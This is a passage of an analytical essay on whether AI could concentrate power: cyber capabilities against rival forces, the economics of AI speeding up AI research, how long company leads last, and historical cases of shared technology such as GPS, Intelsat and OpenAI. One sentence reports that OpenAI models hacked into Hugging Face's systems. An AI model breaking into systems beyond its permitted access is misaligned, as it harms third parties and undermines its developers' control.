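A cyberattack meant to seize a rival's forces would have to work almost everywhere at once. If the rival has 20 separate units that could strike back and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of seizing each, the chance of seizing them all is only 36 percent. If all 20 run the same software and the attack depends on one shared flaw, the chance is 95 percent. A state can protect itself by using different systems, keeping some of them off any network and making sure soldiers can cut the power by hand. These precautions cost money and may slow its forces down, so a state that feels pressed to automate quickly might skip them.

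No test from 2026 closely resembles this case. The tests simulate the networks of imaginary companies, and taking control of an office's computers does not show that a model can command a foreign army. Cyber capabilities give premise 3 real but limited support. They could help a state that already has other means of force, and they could do much more against a rival that puts its weapons under the control of software with shared flaws.

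### Selling to both sides

The maker of the best model may profit without attacking anyone. In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, the economist Noah Smith argues that if attackers use a very powerful model, defenders need one at least as good, and vice versa, so both sides have to pay the model's maker. Even if attackers never get the best model, defenders still have to buy it to find the flaws it can now expose.

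This satisfies one of Rosen's conditions for a winner-take-all market, that the second best is a poor substitute for the best. A slightly worse translation program is still useful, but a slightly worse defence may fail. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes Drew Breunig's related point that if a model keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays for its computing, securing a system requires spending more on the search than attackers will.

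Breunig's rule is too strict for shared software. Thousands of companies can split the cost of searching one operating system for flaws, and a single patch protects them all, but each company has to pay to search the code that only it uses. Defenders also don't have to match an attacker's spending on flaws that have already been fixed.

Smith's prediction depends on Mythos Preview being as good as Anthropic claimed, and he says it isn't clear how well AI companies can keep competitors out. GPT-5.5 gave buyers a second supplier almost at once, and open models limit what anyone will pay for routine searches. The leading developer can charge a high price only for what its rivals can't yet find, which is roughly the last half year of progress by AISI's figures. It may still earn a great deal if each new model keeps that lead. It also decides who gets the best defence first, and Segal, in *The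 AI Balance of Power*, thinks such companies could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute.

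## Power from AI that speeds up AI research

The best closed models lead the open ones in cyber capabilities by about half a year, and a lead like that would matter far more to a company that could use its AI to build the next model faster. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that this could give one company the power of a state. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and she finds ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. But if AI greatly sped up AI research, capability would double faster, and a company with the same lead of a few months could be far more capable than the others. Cotra thinks there is a good chance of this happening if a company is a few months ahead around "AI research parity", roughly the point at which AI is as good as people at AI research.

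She expects people to depend more and more on AI for protection against AI, as software developers already do when they race attackers to find flaws. A slightly weaker AI from a rival company may be good enough for that job, but a vastly weaker one won't be, so in her example people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude.

Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI progress becomes. It also depends on whether rivals can copy the leader's discoveries as fast as the leader makes them.

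### How the feedback works

A company can improve its AI by using more computing power or by finding better algorithms, which achieve the same performance with less computing power. To find them, people propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. An AI that takes over some of this work helps find better algorithms, which make the next AI better and able to take over more of the work.

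According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff worked like those of any other technology company until 2023. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and since 2025 they have used agents, AI systems that work through a task on their own, to write and edit whole files.

AI's effect on the pace of AI research can stay small for a long time and then grow quickly. Suppose people contribute 99 units of research effort a year and AI contributes 1, and AI's contribution grows tenfold every year. The total goes from 100 to 109, then 199, then 1,099. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same reasoning to research in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast.

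AI that speeds up AI research is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, note that some people use the term for any feedback in which AI helps build better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Anthropic uses it in the last sense, and The Decoder reports that the company says this hasn't happened yet.

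### When progress accelerates and when it fades

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), those two researchers and seven other economists worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for growth to speed up. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing to train an equally capable model. If efficiency stands at 100 and gains 30 in a year, it grows by 30 percent. At 200, it has to gain 60 a year to keep growing at that rate. Growth therefore speeds up only if doubling efficiency more than doubles the yearly gain.

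With simplified symbols, the condition is:

*s* + *c* × *r* > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. *s* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the yearly gain, *c* is their effect on the AI's capabilities, and *r* is the effect of those capabilities on the yearly gain. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more researchers. AI adds *c* × *r* to *s*, and if the total is above 1, progress speeds up even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

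If the first doubling of efficiency takes four months and the sum never changes, later doublings take this many months:

| Doubling | Sum of 0.5 | Sum of 1 | Sum of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 5.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 11.3 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Fifth | 16 | 4 | 1 |

With a sum of 1.5, a leader three months ahead starts with algorithms about 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's. That ratio grows to 8 after a year and to 31 one month later. This widening lead is Cotra's scenario. With a sum of 0.5, the follower gradually catches up without copying anything.

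AI research could start to accelerate while people still do part of the work, and full automation wouldn't guarantee an acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion, but progress would slow down if ideas got harder to find faster than the machines improved.

The sum is unlikely to stay the same for long. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples and is good at reaching the low fruit. The robot may strip the lower branches in a day and then contribute little until someone builds a taller one.

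The need for experiments also limits how much AI can speed up research. An AI might propose a hundred new training methods, but testing them on real models takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments, and the rest for the final training of its models. If AI produces many more ideas but the supply of chips doesn't grow, most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested.

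AI may also improve only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only to 50.5% of what it was, and further work on the cheaper step would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress is fast until it reaches a part that AI can't yet speed up. Some improvements are also limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

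Some better algorithms help only in very large models. A company that discovers them faster than it can buy chips will have to wait for more chips before it benefits much from the algorithms. A shortage of good training data could also slow progress, although AI might help produce more data.

Even if AI does speed up AI research, the gains might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to improve quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than at messier work. The leader could then have far better algorithms than its rivals but be only a little better at running a factory or a ministry. That would weaken premise 1 more for economic power than for cyber capabilities, because it is easy to check whether an exploit works.

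### What the companies have measured

The most direct figures come from the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led under 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, and did none of the work fully autonomously.

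Anthropic based the index on internal messages and other records, and used its own models to do the rating. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. Until they check the index, its steep rise is better evidence than its exact level. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still cited the August figure on 17 October 2026.

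The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is consistent with the index. If Claude did 26 percent of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the rest, but someone still has to supervise it.

Other company figures have the same weakness. Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but code can be longer without doing more, and The Decoder calls the real gain in productivity unclear.

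Experiments give better evidence about research itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. The agents closed 97 percent of the problem's performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But the agents worked a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of computing. In another test, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

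Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this feedback can sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that making algorithms about 15 percent more efficient adds one point to a model's score. They also estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each been tripling every year, which suggests that 15 percent more effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. The feedback therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

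Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9 percent a point. Reaching the threshold would take more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

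The true figure may well be lower, because they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of training, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which Anthropic's engineers would already have passed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI says the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. If the whole gain came from the last 8 points, the figure for those points would be above 15 percent.

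So nobody can say with much confidence which side of the threshold the companies are on. The two METR researchers write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power (chips and algorithms combined) would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In a series of lectures in 2026, Christiano expected much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. This is compatible with his older view that new technologies usually spread, since progress can speed up for everyone.

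Outsiders may not notice an acceleration until it is well under way. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than people. One OpenAI chart gives a hint of that share. According to Willison (2026), it shows the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, a working year's use would cost about $150,000, probably still less than the researcher's pay.

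### How long leads have lasted

So far, leads among the top companies have been short. Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay there was about seven weeks. This is strong evidence against the claim that whoever is ahead today will stay ahead, at least while people still do most of the AI research.

But the count exaggerates how often companies overtake one another. If three equally good companies each release a better model every 21 weeks, at evenly spaced times, the top place changes every seven weeks even though none of them falls behind in its research. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, so the company with the best public model doesn't always have the best model overall.

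The Arena ranking, in which people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer, gives a similar result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other in March 2026. With a 25-point gap, voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 54 percent of the time. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, a gap at which voters would still prefer its answer about 39 percent of the time. These votes are a better guide to which companies can sell a chatbot than to which can automate research, because two models may write equally good letters even if only one of them can run an experiment.

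Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, which is at the short end of the lag AISI found in cyber tasks. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model's lead over the best open one in Arena score grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026. With a 3.3 percent lead, voters prefer the closed model about 57 percent of the time.

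None of this directly tests Cotra's argument, which is about what happens to a short lead once people no longer do most of the research. Claude led hardly any of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so nearly all the leads Epoch AI counted come from a period when people still did most of the work. But the record does mean that the eventual winner might be whichever company happens to be a few weeks ahead when the feedback takes hold.

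A leader that pauses as a precaution can also lose a few weeks of its lead if its rivals don't pause. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How followers catch up

Followers learn from the leader in several ways, and learn different things from each. For example, a publication may reveal a whole method or only that one exists, which still helps rivals decide where to look.

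AI companies learn what their rivals don't publish, including which experiments failed, by hiring their rivals' employees. The largest AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, so at least half of their employees have been there for less than a year. Those who came from a rival know a good deal about how that company works.

A follower can also ask the leader's model many questions and train its own model on the answers. This copies much of the model's behaviour cheaply, but it doesn't reveal how the leader will build the next one. The method works only if the leader lets outsiders use the model. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their strongest models in 2026 because of the models' cyber capabilities, and such restrictions also make copying harder.

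A thief who steals the weights of the leader's current model matches the leader only until the leader's next model, unless the thief can use the stolen one for research. That research requires chips, and a thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power can run only a tenth as many copies of the model.

Chips, power stations and money are much harder to copy than ideas. They can also make up for worse algorithms, because a model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the computing power used in training. If efficiency triples every year, a follower whose algorithms are four months old needs about 1.4 times as many chips as the leader to match it, and a rich follower can buy them. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the follower would need about 39 times as many. The world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a follower growing at that rate would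 need about three years to increase its computing power 39-fold.

Building data centres faster is difficult even with money. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. This slows down leaders too, but it most hurts those with the least computing power already running.

For now, capital is a weaker barrier to catching up than it looks, because AI companies pay for most of their spending with investors' money. A follower whose backers believe in it can spend as much as the leader. That would change if the leader's revenue grew large enough to pay for research on a scale no investor would match.

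### Would automated research stop the leaks?

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how these channels would change once AI does the research. Kokotajlo thinks most of them run at human speed and would hardly speed up even if the leader progressed a hundred times as fast.

Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks. Today thousands of people know something useful about how their company trains its models, and any of them can change jobs, talk to friends or sell secrets. If AI systems did all the research, hardly anyone would know the important details, and a spy couldn't learn them by taking a research job. He thinks it would be far easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. He also expects a company that is further ahead to be harder to hack.

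Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August, which gives some idea of how AI that speeds up AI research might begin to concentrate power. But people still supervise the agents, and those people can leave.

Davidson accepts that there would be less spying, but says spying accounts for only a small part of diffusion. He thinks that sales and publications matter more, and that followers could use the AI they had bought to speed up their copying.

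Kokotajlo answers that the followers wouldn't have good enough AI in time. Davidson partly agrees. He thinks that in a very fast acceleration, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast, so copying could be too slow. But he expects the acceleration in software to end at some point, and the follower to have AI about as good as the leader's some months later. If building up robots and factories takes years, the follower could still catch up during that time. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial stages to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the useful factories.

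The number of sellers also matters. If several companies have AI of about the same quality, none of them can keep foreign manufacturers from getting it. A company with no close rival might refuse to sell its AI to anyone who could use it to copy the company's products, or might keep its best system to itself. Davidson's case is therefore strongest when leads are short, as they have been so far, and weakest in the situation Cotra describes. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, which would help foreign manufacturers keep buying AI.

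The best test is whether the followers' lag in months shrinks as progress speeds up. If the pace of the leading models doubled and open-weight models went from four months behind to two, copying would be keeping up, as Davidson expects. If they stayed four months behind, the capability gap would widen, as Kokotajlo expects. But a constant lag wouldn't prove that leaks had stopped, because leaks might be keeping the followers from falling further behind.

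The lag that AISI measured in cyber tasks shrank between 2025 and 2026. This slightly favours Davidson, but people were still doing most of the research. The test also has to date each model from the day a company first uses it internally. Otherwise, a leader that releases its models later and later would seem to be losing its lead even as the lead grew.

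## What a funder gains when the technology is for everyone

So far, followers have had to buy, imitate or steal technology the leader wanted to keep to itself. Premise 4 concerns a funder that wants followers to have the technology.

Almost any funder gains something by paying for research, such as skilled staff, a good reputation or a few months' head start. But the premise holds only if the funder ends up ahead of the people it shared with and stays there, which depends largely on what it shares.

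### Four things a funder can share

| What the funder shares | What others get | What the funder keeps | Can it take this back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | Papers, designs or source code | Earlier knowledge, trained people, equipment | No, but it can stop publishing |
| The finished product | A working copy | The means to make the next version, and often the technical standard | No, unless the product needs its supplies or updates |
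| Access to a service | Use of a system the funder runs | The system, records of its use, the power to cut users off | Yes |
| Control over decisions | Votes on what to build and who may use it | Its own votes, and usually the staff and equipment | Only by leaving or breaking the agreement |

A funder that has developed a vaccine could publish the recipe, ship doses, vaccinate visitors at its own clinics, or give other governments votes on where the doses go. All four can protect people this year. But if the virus mutates, a country with the recipe and a factory can make a new version itself instead of having to ask for more doses.

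An AI company that publishes a model's weights gives others a finished product, but not the knowledge of how to train a better one. If it sells access over the internet instead, others get only the use of the model.

### Why published knowledge isn't free to use

A published discovery helps only those who can understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

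Firms do research both to make discoveries and to understand what others discover. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) showed in *Innovation and Learning* that leaks of research findings may encourage firms to do research, since a firm needs its own expertise to profit from what other firms leak. Economists had traditionally expected leaks to discourage research, because a firm gains less from a discovery its rivals can use.

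A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. It no longer knows enough to tell which advances matter, so it sees little reason to resume investing, and catching up becomes more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". Hiring experts helps less than one might expect, because they need time to learn how the firm works, and much of that knowledge has never been written down.

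This supports premise 4 when the rivals are countries and firms that do no research in the field. It supports the premise much less when they are close rivals, whose own laboratories can quickly use published results. Everyone who does the research gains the advantage, and a funder that pays others to do it may not.

Absorptive capacity also matters less when the knowledge is easy to use. A hospital can use a downloaded AI model without understanding how it was trained, although the hospital couldn't train the next one.

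### Everything published, six months late

Suppose a funder publishes everything it learns after six months, and a follower with a good laboratory needs another three months to put it to use. The follower is nine months behind. If the funder keeps publishing on the same schedule, the follower will still be nine months behind in twenty years.

Those nine months are an upper limit, provided that the follower can afford the equipment. It may be less far behind if it makes discoveries of its own. But a follower without a laboratory might need 18 months to absorb each publication, which would put it two years behind. The table gives the funder's capability as a multiple of the follower's:

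| Capability doubles every | Published at once, absorbed in 3 months | Published after 6 months, absorbed in 3 | Published after 6 months, absorbed in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 4.8 | 64 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 23 | about 4,100 |

A funder that publishes everything promptly still has a lead, but it is small unless progress is very fast or others are slow to absorb what was published. In an ordinary industry, a three-month lead is rarely worth much.

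The funder can also stop publishing. A follower with no research of its own takes three months to absorb the last publication, then falls another month behind every month. A year after the last publication, it is 18 months behind. With a doubling time of four months, the funder's advantage has grown from about 5 times to 23 times.

The value of a delay depends on what the funder can do during it. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), notes that the originator of an idea may have a temporary monopoly even if it shares the idea with everyone immediately, because copying takes time. It might use that time to trade on its knowledge in financial markets. It may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. If a mining company invents a way to reach difficult ore and lets everyone copy the method, it still profits from its own deposits.

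### How little an innovator keeps

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, concluded that innovators in the United States had captured only a minuscule fraction of the value their innovations created. In a 2004 version, he estimated the share at about 2.2 percent. Most of the rest goes to customers, because competition leads to lower prices and better products.

Suppose a country with a quarter of world output makes a discovery. Its firms keep 2.2 percent of the value as extra profit, and every country, including this one, shares in the rest according to the size of its economy. The country then gets 26.7 percent of the gains instead of 25, so even a very valuable discovery would barely change the balance between countries.

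A company could gain much more relative to its size. If AI doubled world output and one company kept 2.2 percent of the increase, it would earn about 2.5 trillion dollars a year. That would make it richer than any company today, but it wouldn't have most of the world's income.

Nordhaus's estimate is an average for the American economy since the Second World War, when competitors could usually copy an innovation. An owner of the only AI able to do most kinds of work might keep far more of the value it creates. The estimate also covers only money, so it leaves out what a seller can obtain by threatening not to sell.

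His finding is compatible with Cohen and Levinthal's. Farmers can get most of the benefit of better tractors without being able to build one. Similarly, a country might get nearly its full share of the wealth from a technology and still depend on someone else for the next version.

### The internet and its hubs

The US Defense Department began paying for the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, in the 1960s. Its researchers later published the protocols, the rules computers on different networks use to exchange data, and anyone could use them without paying or asking permission.

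The United States gained a great deal of power from the internet anyway. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) attribute this to hubs, the few points in a network through which most of its traffic passes. New users tend to join the services that already have the most users, so a network that starts out dispersed can become very centralised. American and other Western firms led in the relevant technologies during the latest wave of globalisation, so many of the hubs ended up in the United States.

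American law also helped. A 1996 provision protected online companies from liability for what their users posted, which let firms such as Facebook and YouTube grow quickly without checking every post.

A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or cut others off, which they call the "chokepoint effect". The United States used the internet extensively for surveillance, which Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, called "a home game for us." U.S. intelligence agencies obtained foreigners' data from American technology companies and copied traffic where undersea cables come ashore.

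The United States did not use the internet in the same way to cut countries off. The government had few legal tools to make companies do so, and it thought an open internet served American interests.

The United States has used a chokepoint in finance. Banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, an organisation based in Belgium. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, and Iran made restoring the connection a priority in the nuclear negotiations that followed. The United States had also demanded SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001, a demand that was especially hard to refuse because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia.

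A government can gain power over a technology without funding it. The American government gained leverage over SWIFT, which banks had founded to replace telegrams and telex. Funding a technology also does not guarantee power over it. CERN, a physics laboratory funded by European governments, put the software of the World Wide Web in the public domain in 1993, and American companies came to dominate the web.

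American taxpayers also funded a technology in which a foreign company now leads. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), US national laboratories made major breakthroughs in the 1990s in using extreme ultraviolet light to print chips. The Dutch company ASML obtained a licence to the technology and is now the only company that can make the machines, which cost about $200 million or more each.

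Even a hub gives less power than premise 4 might suggest. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes a state's gain from its position in a network as a bargaining advantage, which is weaker than control. The advantage lasts only while others would lose more by leaving the network than by staying. China kept out the main American internet companies and built its own, though Farrell and Newman think smaller states and democracies would find this much harder.

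### GPS and the signal for civilians

The United States built the satellite navigation system GPS for its armed forces. In 1983, after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the system. But the American government kept the satellites, the control stations and a separate encrypted signal for its forces.

From 1990 the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, which was good enough for a ship at sea but not for aiming a missile. During the Gulf War the government had to remove the errors temporarily, because it had too few military receivers and many of its troops were using civilian ones.

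Users also found a way to correct the errors. A ground station at a known location could measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, correcting errors that another part of the government had introduced. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, and civilian receivers became about ten times as accurate overnight. He was able to do so partly because the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region.

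Other powers didn't want to depend on a service that the United States could withdraw. Russia completed its own system at about the same time as GPS, let it decay for lack of money, and restored it by 2011. Europe's Galileo began offering services in 2016, and China completed its global system in 2020, a quarter-century after GPS was fully operational. An ordinary phone now uses several of these systems.

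GPS is therefore the best support for premise 4 among these cases, because the United States offered a service to everyone and still kept a real advantage for decades. But the lead lasted mainly because satellites are expensive and most countries were content with a free signal, and it shrank once others paid for their own satellites.

### Intelsat and the shrinking American share

The United States also shared control of Intelsat, which it founded with other Western countries in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Each member invested in proportion to its expected use and had a matching share of the votes. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with 61 percent of the votes, so its partners couldn't outvote it. Comsat also managed the system.

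The other members accepted this as a temporary arrangement, which the founders had promised to renegotiate. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973, and this time the funder did give up its control. The agreement tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites, limited any member's vote to 40 percent and took management away from Comsat in stages. As more countries joined and increased their traffic, the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s.

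The United States kept its technical lead for longer. American companies remained the main builders of Intelsat's satellites, and at first only the United States could launch them for the West. When France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they didn't use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. The Europeans resented this condition, and it became one of their reasons for developing the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

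The other members' votes in Intelsat gave them a say over the shared system, but they had to build their own rockets.

Users of a private service may have no vote in how it is run. Stanford University notes that Ukraine's army has relied on the satellite network Starlink and that the company's chief executive restricted the army's access several times, which affected Ukrainian strategy.

### The Baruch Plan

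In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. It would have the right to inspect any country, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

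The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors and reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had bombs. Even after the bombs were gone, American engineers would have known how to make more, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up the research it needed to learn how. It also expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the authority.

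The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls later. The United States would have had to give up its weapons before it could check whether anyone else was building them. Neither government would go first, and the plan failed.

The Soviet objection was well founded. The American report behind the plan acknowledged that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the arrangement broke down during the transition. But it also suggested spreading the authority's plants across countries, so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory. In the long run this would have removed much of the American lead in equipment, though not in experience.

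The plan never took effect, so we can't tell from it whether such sharing works. But it shows that followers may reject an offer of equality if they would first have to remain inferior for an unknown time.

### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit research company that would develop AI to benefit humanity, without needing to make money for investors. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of its founders, as arguing that nobody could have an AI "superpower" if everyone had AI.

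Many people shared this fear. In *Clopen AI*, a short analysis for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) wrote that it was justified to worry about concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. But she also said that AI safety researchers disagreed about how open the research should be, and asked which parts of it to publish.

OpenAI's founders had discussed this privately, in emails that became public in 2024 when Musk sued the organisation. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The project therefore aimed from the beginning to lead in AI development and to share the technology.

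In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI launched, the researcher Ilya Sutskever wrote that it should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that it would be fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. In the table's terms, the founders had already decided that their promise covered the product or its benefits but not the knowledge.

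In 2017, OpenAI's founders were planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to run it. Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that he could end up with absolute control over AGI, and reminded him that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an AI dictatorship. Musk left the board in 2018.

OpenAI then gradually shared less. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing power, and in 2020 it offered its language model GPT-3 only as a paid service. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. It did publish the weights of two smaller models in August 2025. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit has appointed the board of the for-profit company, of which it initially owned about 26 percent.

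The public got useful products, many of them free, but OpenAI kept the research, the models and the hardware. It has a commercial lead over most of its rivals, as expected from premise 4, but it gained that lead after it had largely stopped sharing its knowledge. The early donors gained less. Musk gave tens of millions of dollars, received no shares, and founded a competitor in 2023. As with chip-printing machines, the advantage went to the organisation that developed the technology.

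### What openness leaves with the leader

Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences between AI developers are computing power and data. Publishing algorithms therefore removes a developer's lead in algorithms but not its lead in computing power or data. If a funder has algorithms four times as efficient as a follower's and ten chips to the follower's two, its effective computing power is 20 times the follower's. After it publishes its algorithms, it still has five times as much.

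Bostrom concludes that openness would make influence over advanced AI more closely match the existing distribution of wealth and power, because rich countries and companies can buy chips. So a wealthy funder might lose little by publishing. It could even gain, because others would improve its methods for free and it could run the improved versions on more chips than they have.

But he also describes a case in which openness helps small groups. If developers keep everything secret, each must make every necessary discovery itself, which strongly favours large organisations. If they publish, a small group might contribute the last missing idea. If chips are already plentiful, that group could then overtake everyone, including the funder who paid for most of the earlier work. Premise 4 would then fail even though the contest was still winner-take-all.

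An open-weight release gives followers more than a published algorithm would, because they get a trained model without paying for the training. The developer keeps its training data, the results of its failed experiments and its next model, and it can attach conditions to the release. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

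If a company always publishes its previous model when it finishes a new one, everybody else stays one generation behind. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from companies that trail the leaders by some months. These companies have no overall lead to give away, and free models help them win users from the leaders.

Free products can also weaken the recipients. Bostrom cites an economic model in which research by a philanthropist drives out so much commercial research that growth slows. By Cohen and Levinthal's reasoning, firms that leave a field because they can't compete with a free product may later be locked out of it. The philanthropist would then have a longer lead than if it had charged a normal price. Bostrom thinks a philanthropist funding open science would probably still speed up progress.

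Bostrom's most important objection is that a policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share advanced AI, because the developer can reverse it. A developer could publish its work while AI is weak and stop when the technology becomes decisive, which would keep the early benefits of openness and avoid some later risks. OpenAI followed much the same course, as Sutskever had recommended in his email.

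### Shared projects and shared profits

A credible promise to share the benefits could make the race less dangerous, because developers who expect to benefit even when someone else wins have less reason to cut corners on safety. Bostrom suggests rival developers could own shares in one another, so that each gains from the others' success.

Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Oxford researchers published in 2020, an AI company would promise in advance to give away a large part of any profits that were extraordinary relative to the size of the world economy. Suppose a company earned profits equal to 10 percent of world output and had promised to donate half of everything above 1 percent. It would give away 4.5 percent of world output and keep 5.5 percent, or more than 6 trillion dollars a year, which is nearly as much as the US federal government spends.

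The donation might end poverty in many countries, but it wouldn't reduce the company's technical lead. The recipients would also depend on the company to keep its promise. A court could enforce the promise against an ordinary company, but perhaps not against one more powerful than the court's own state.

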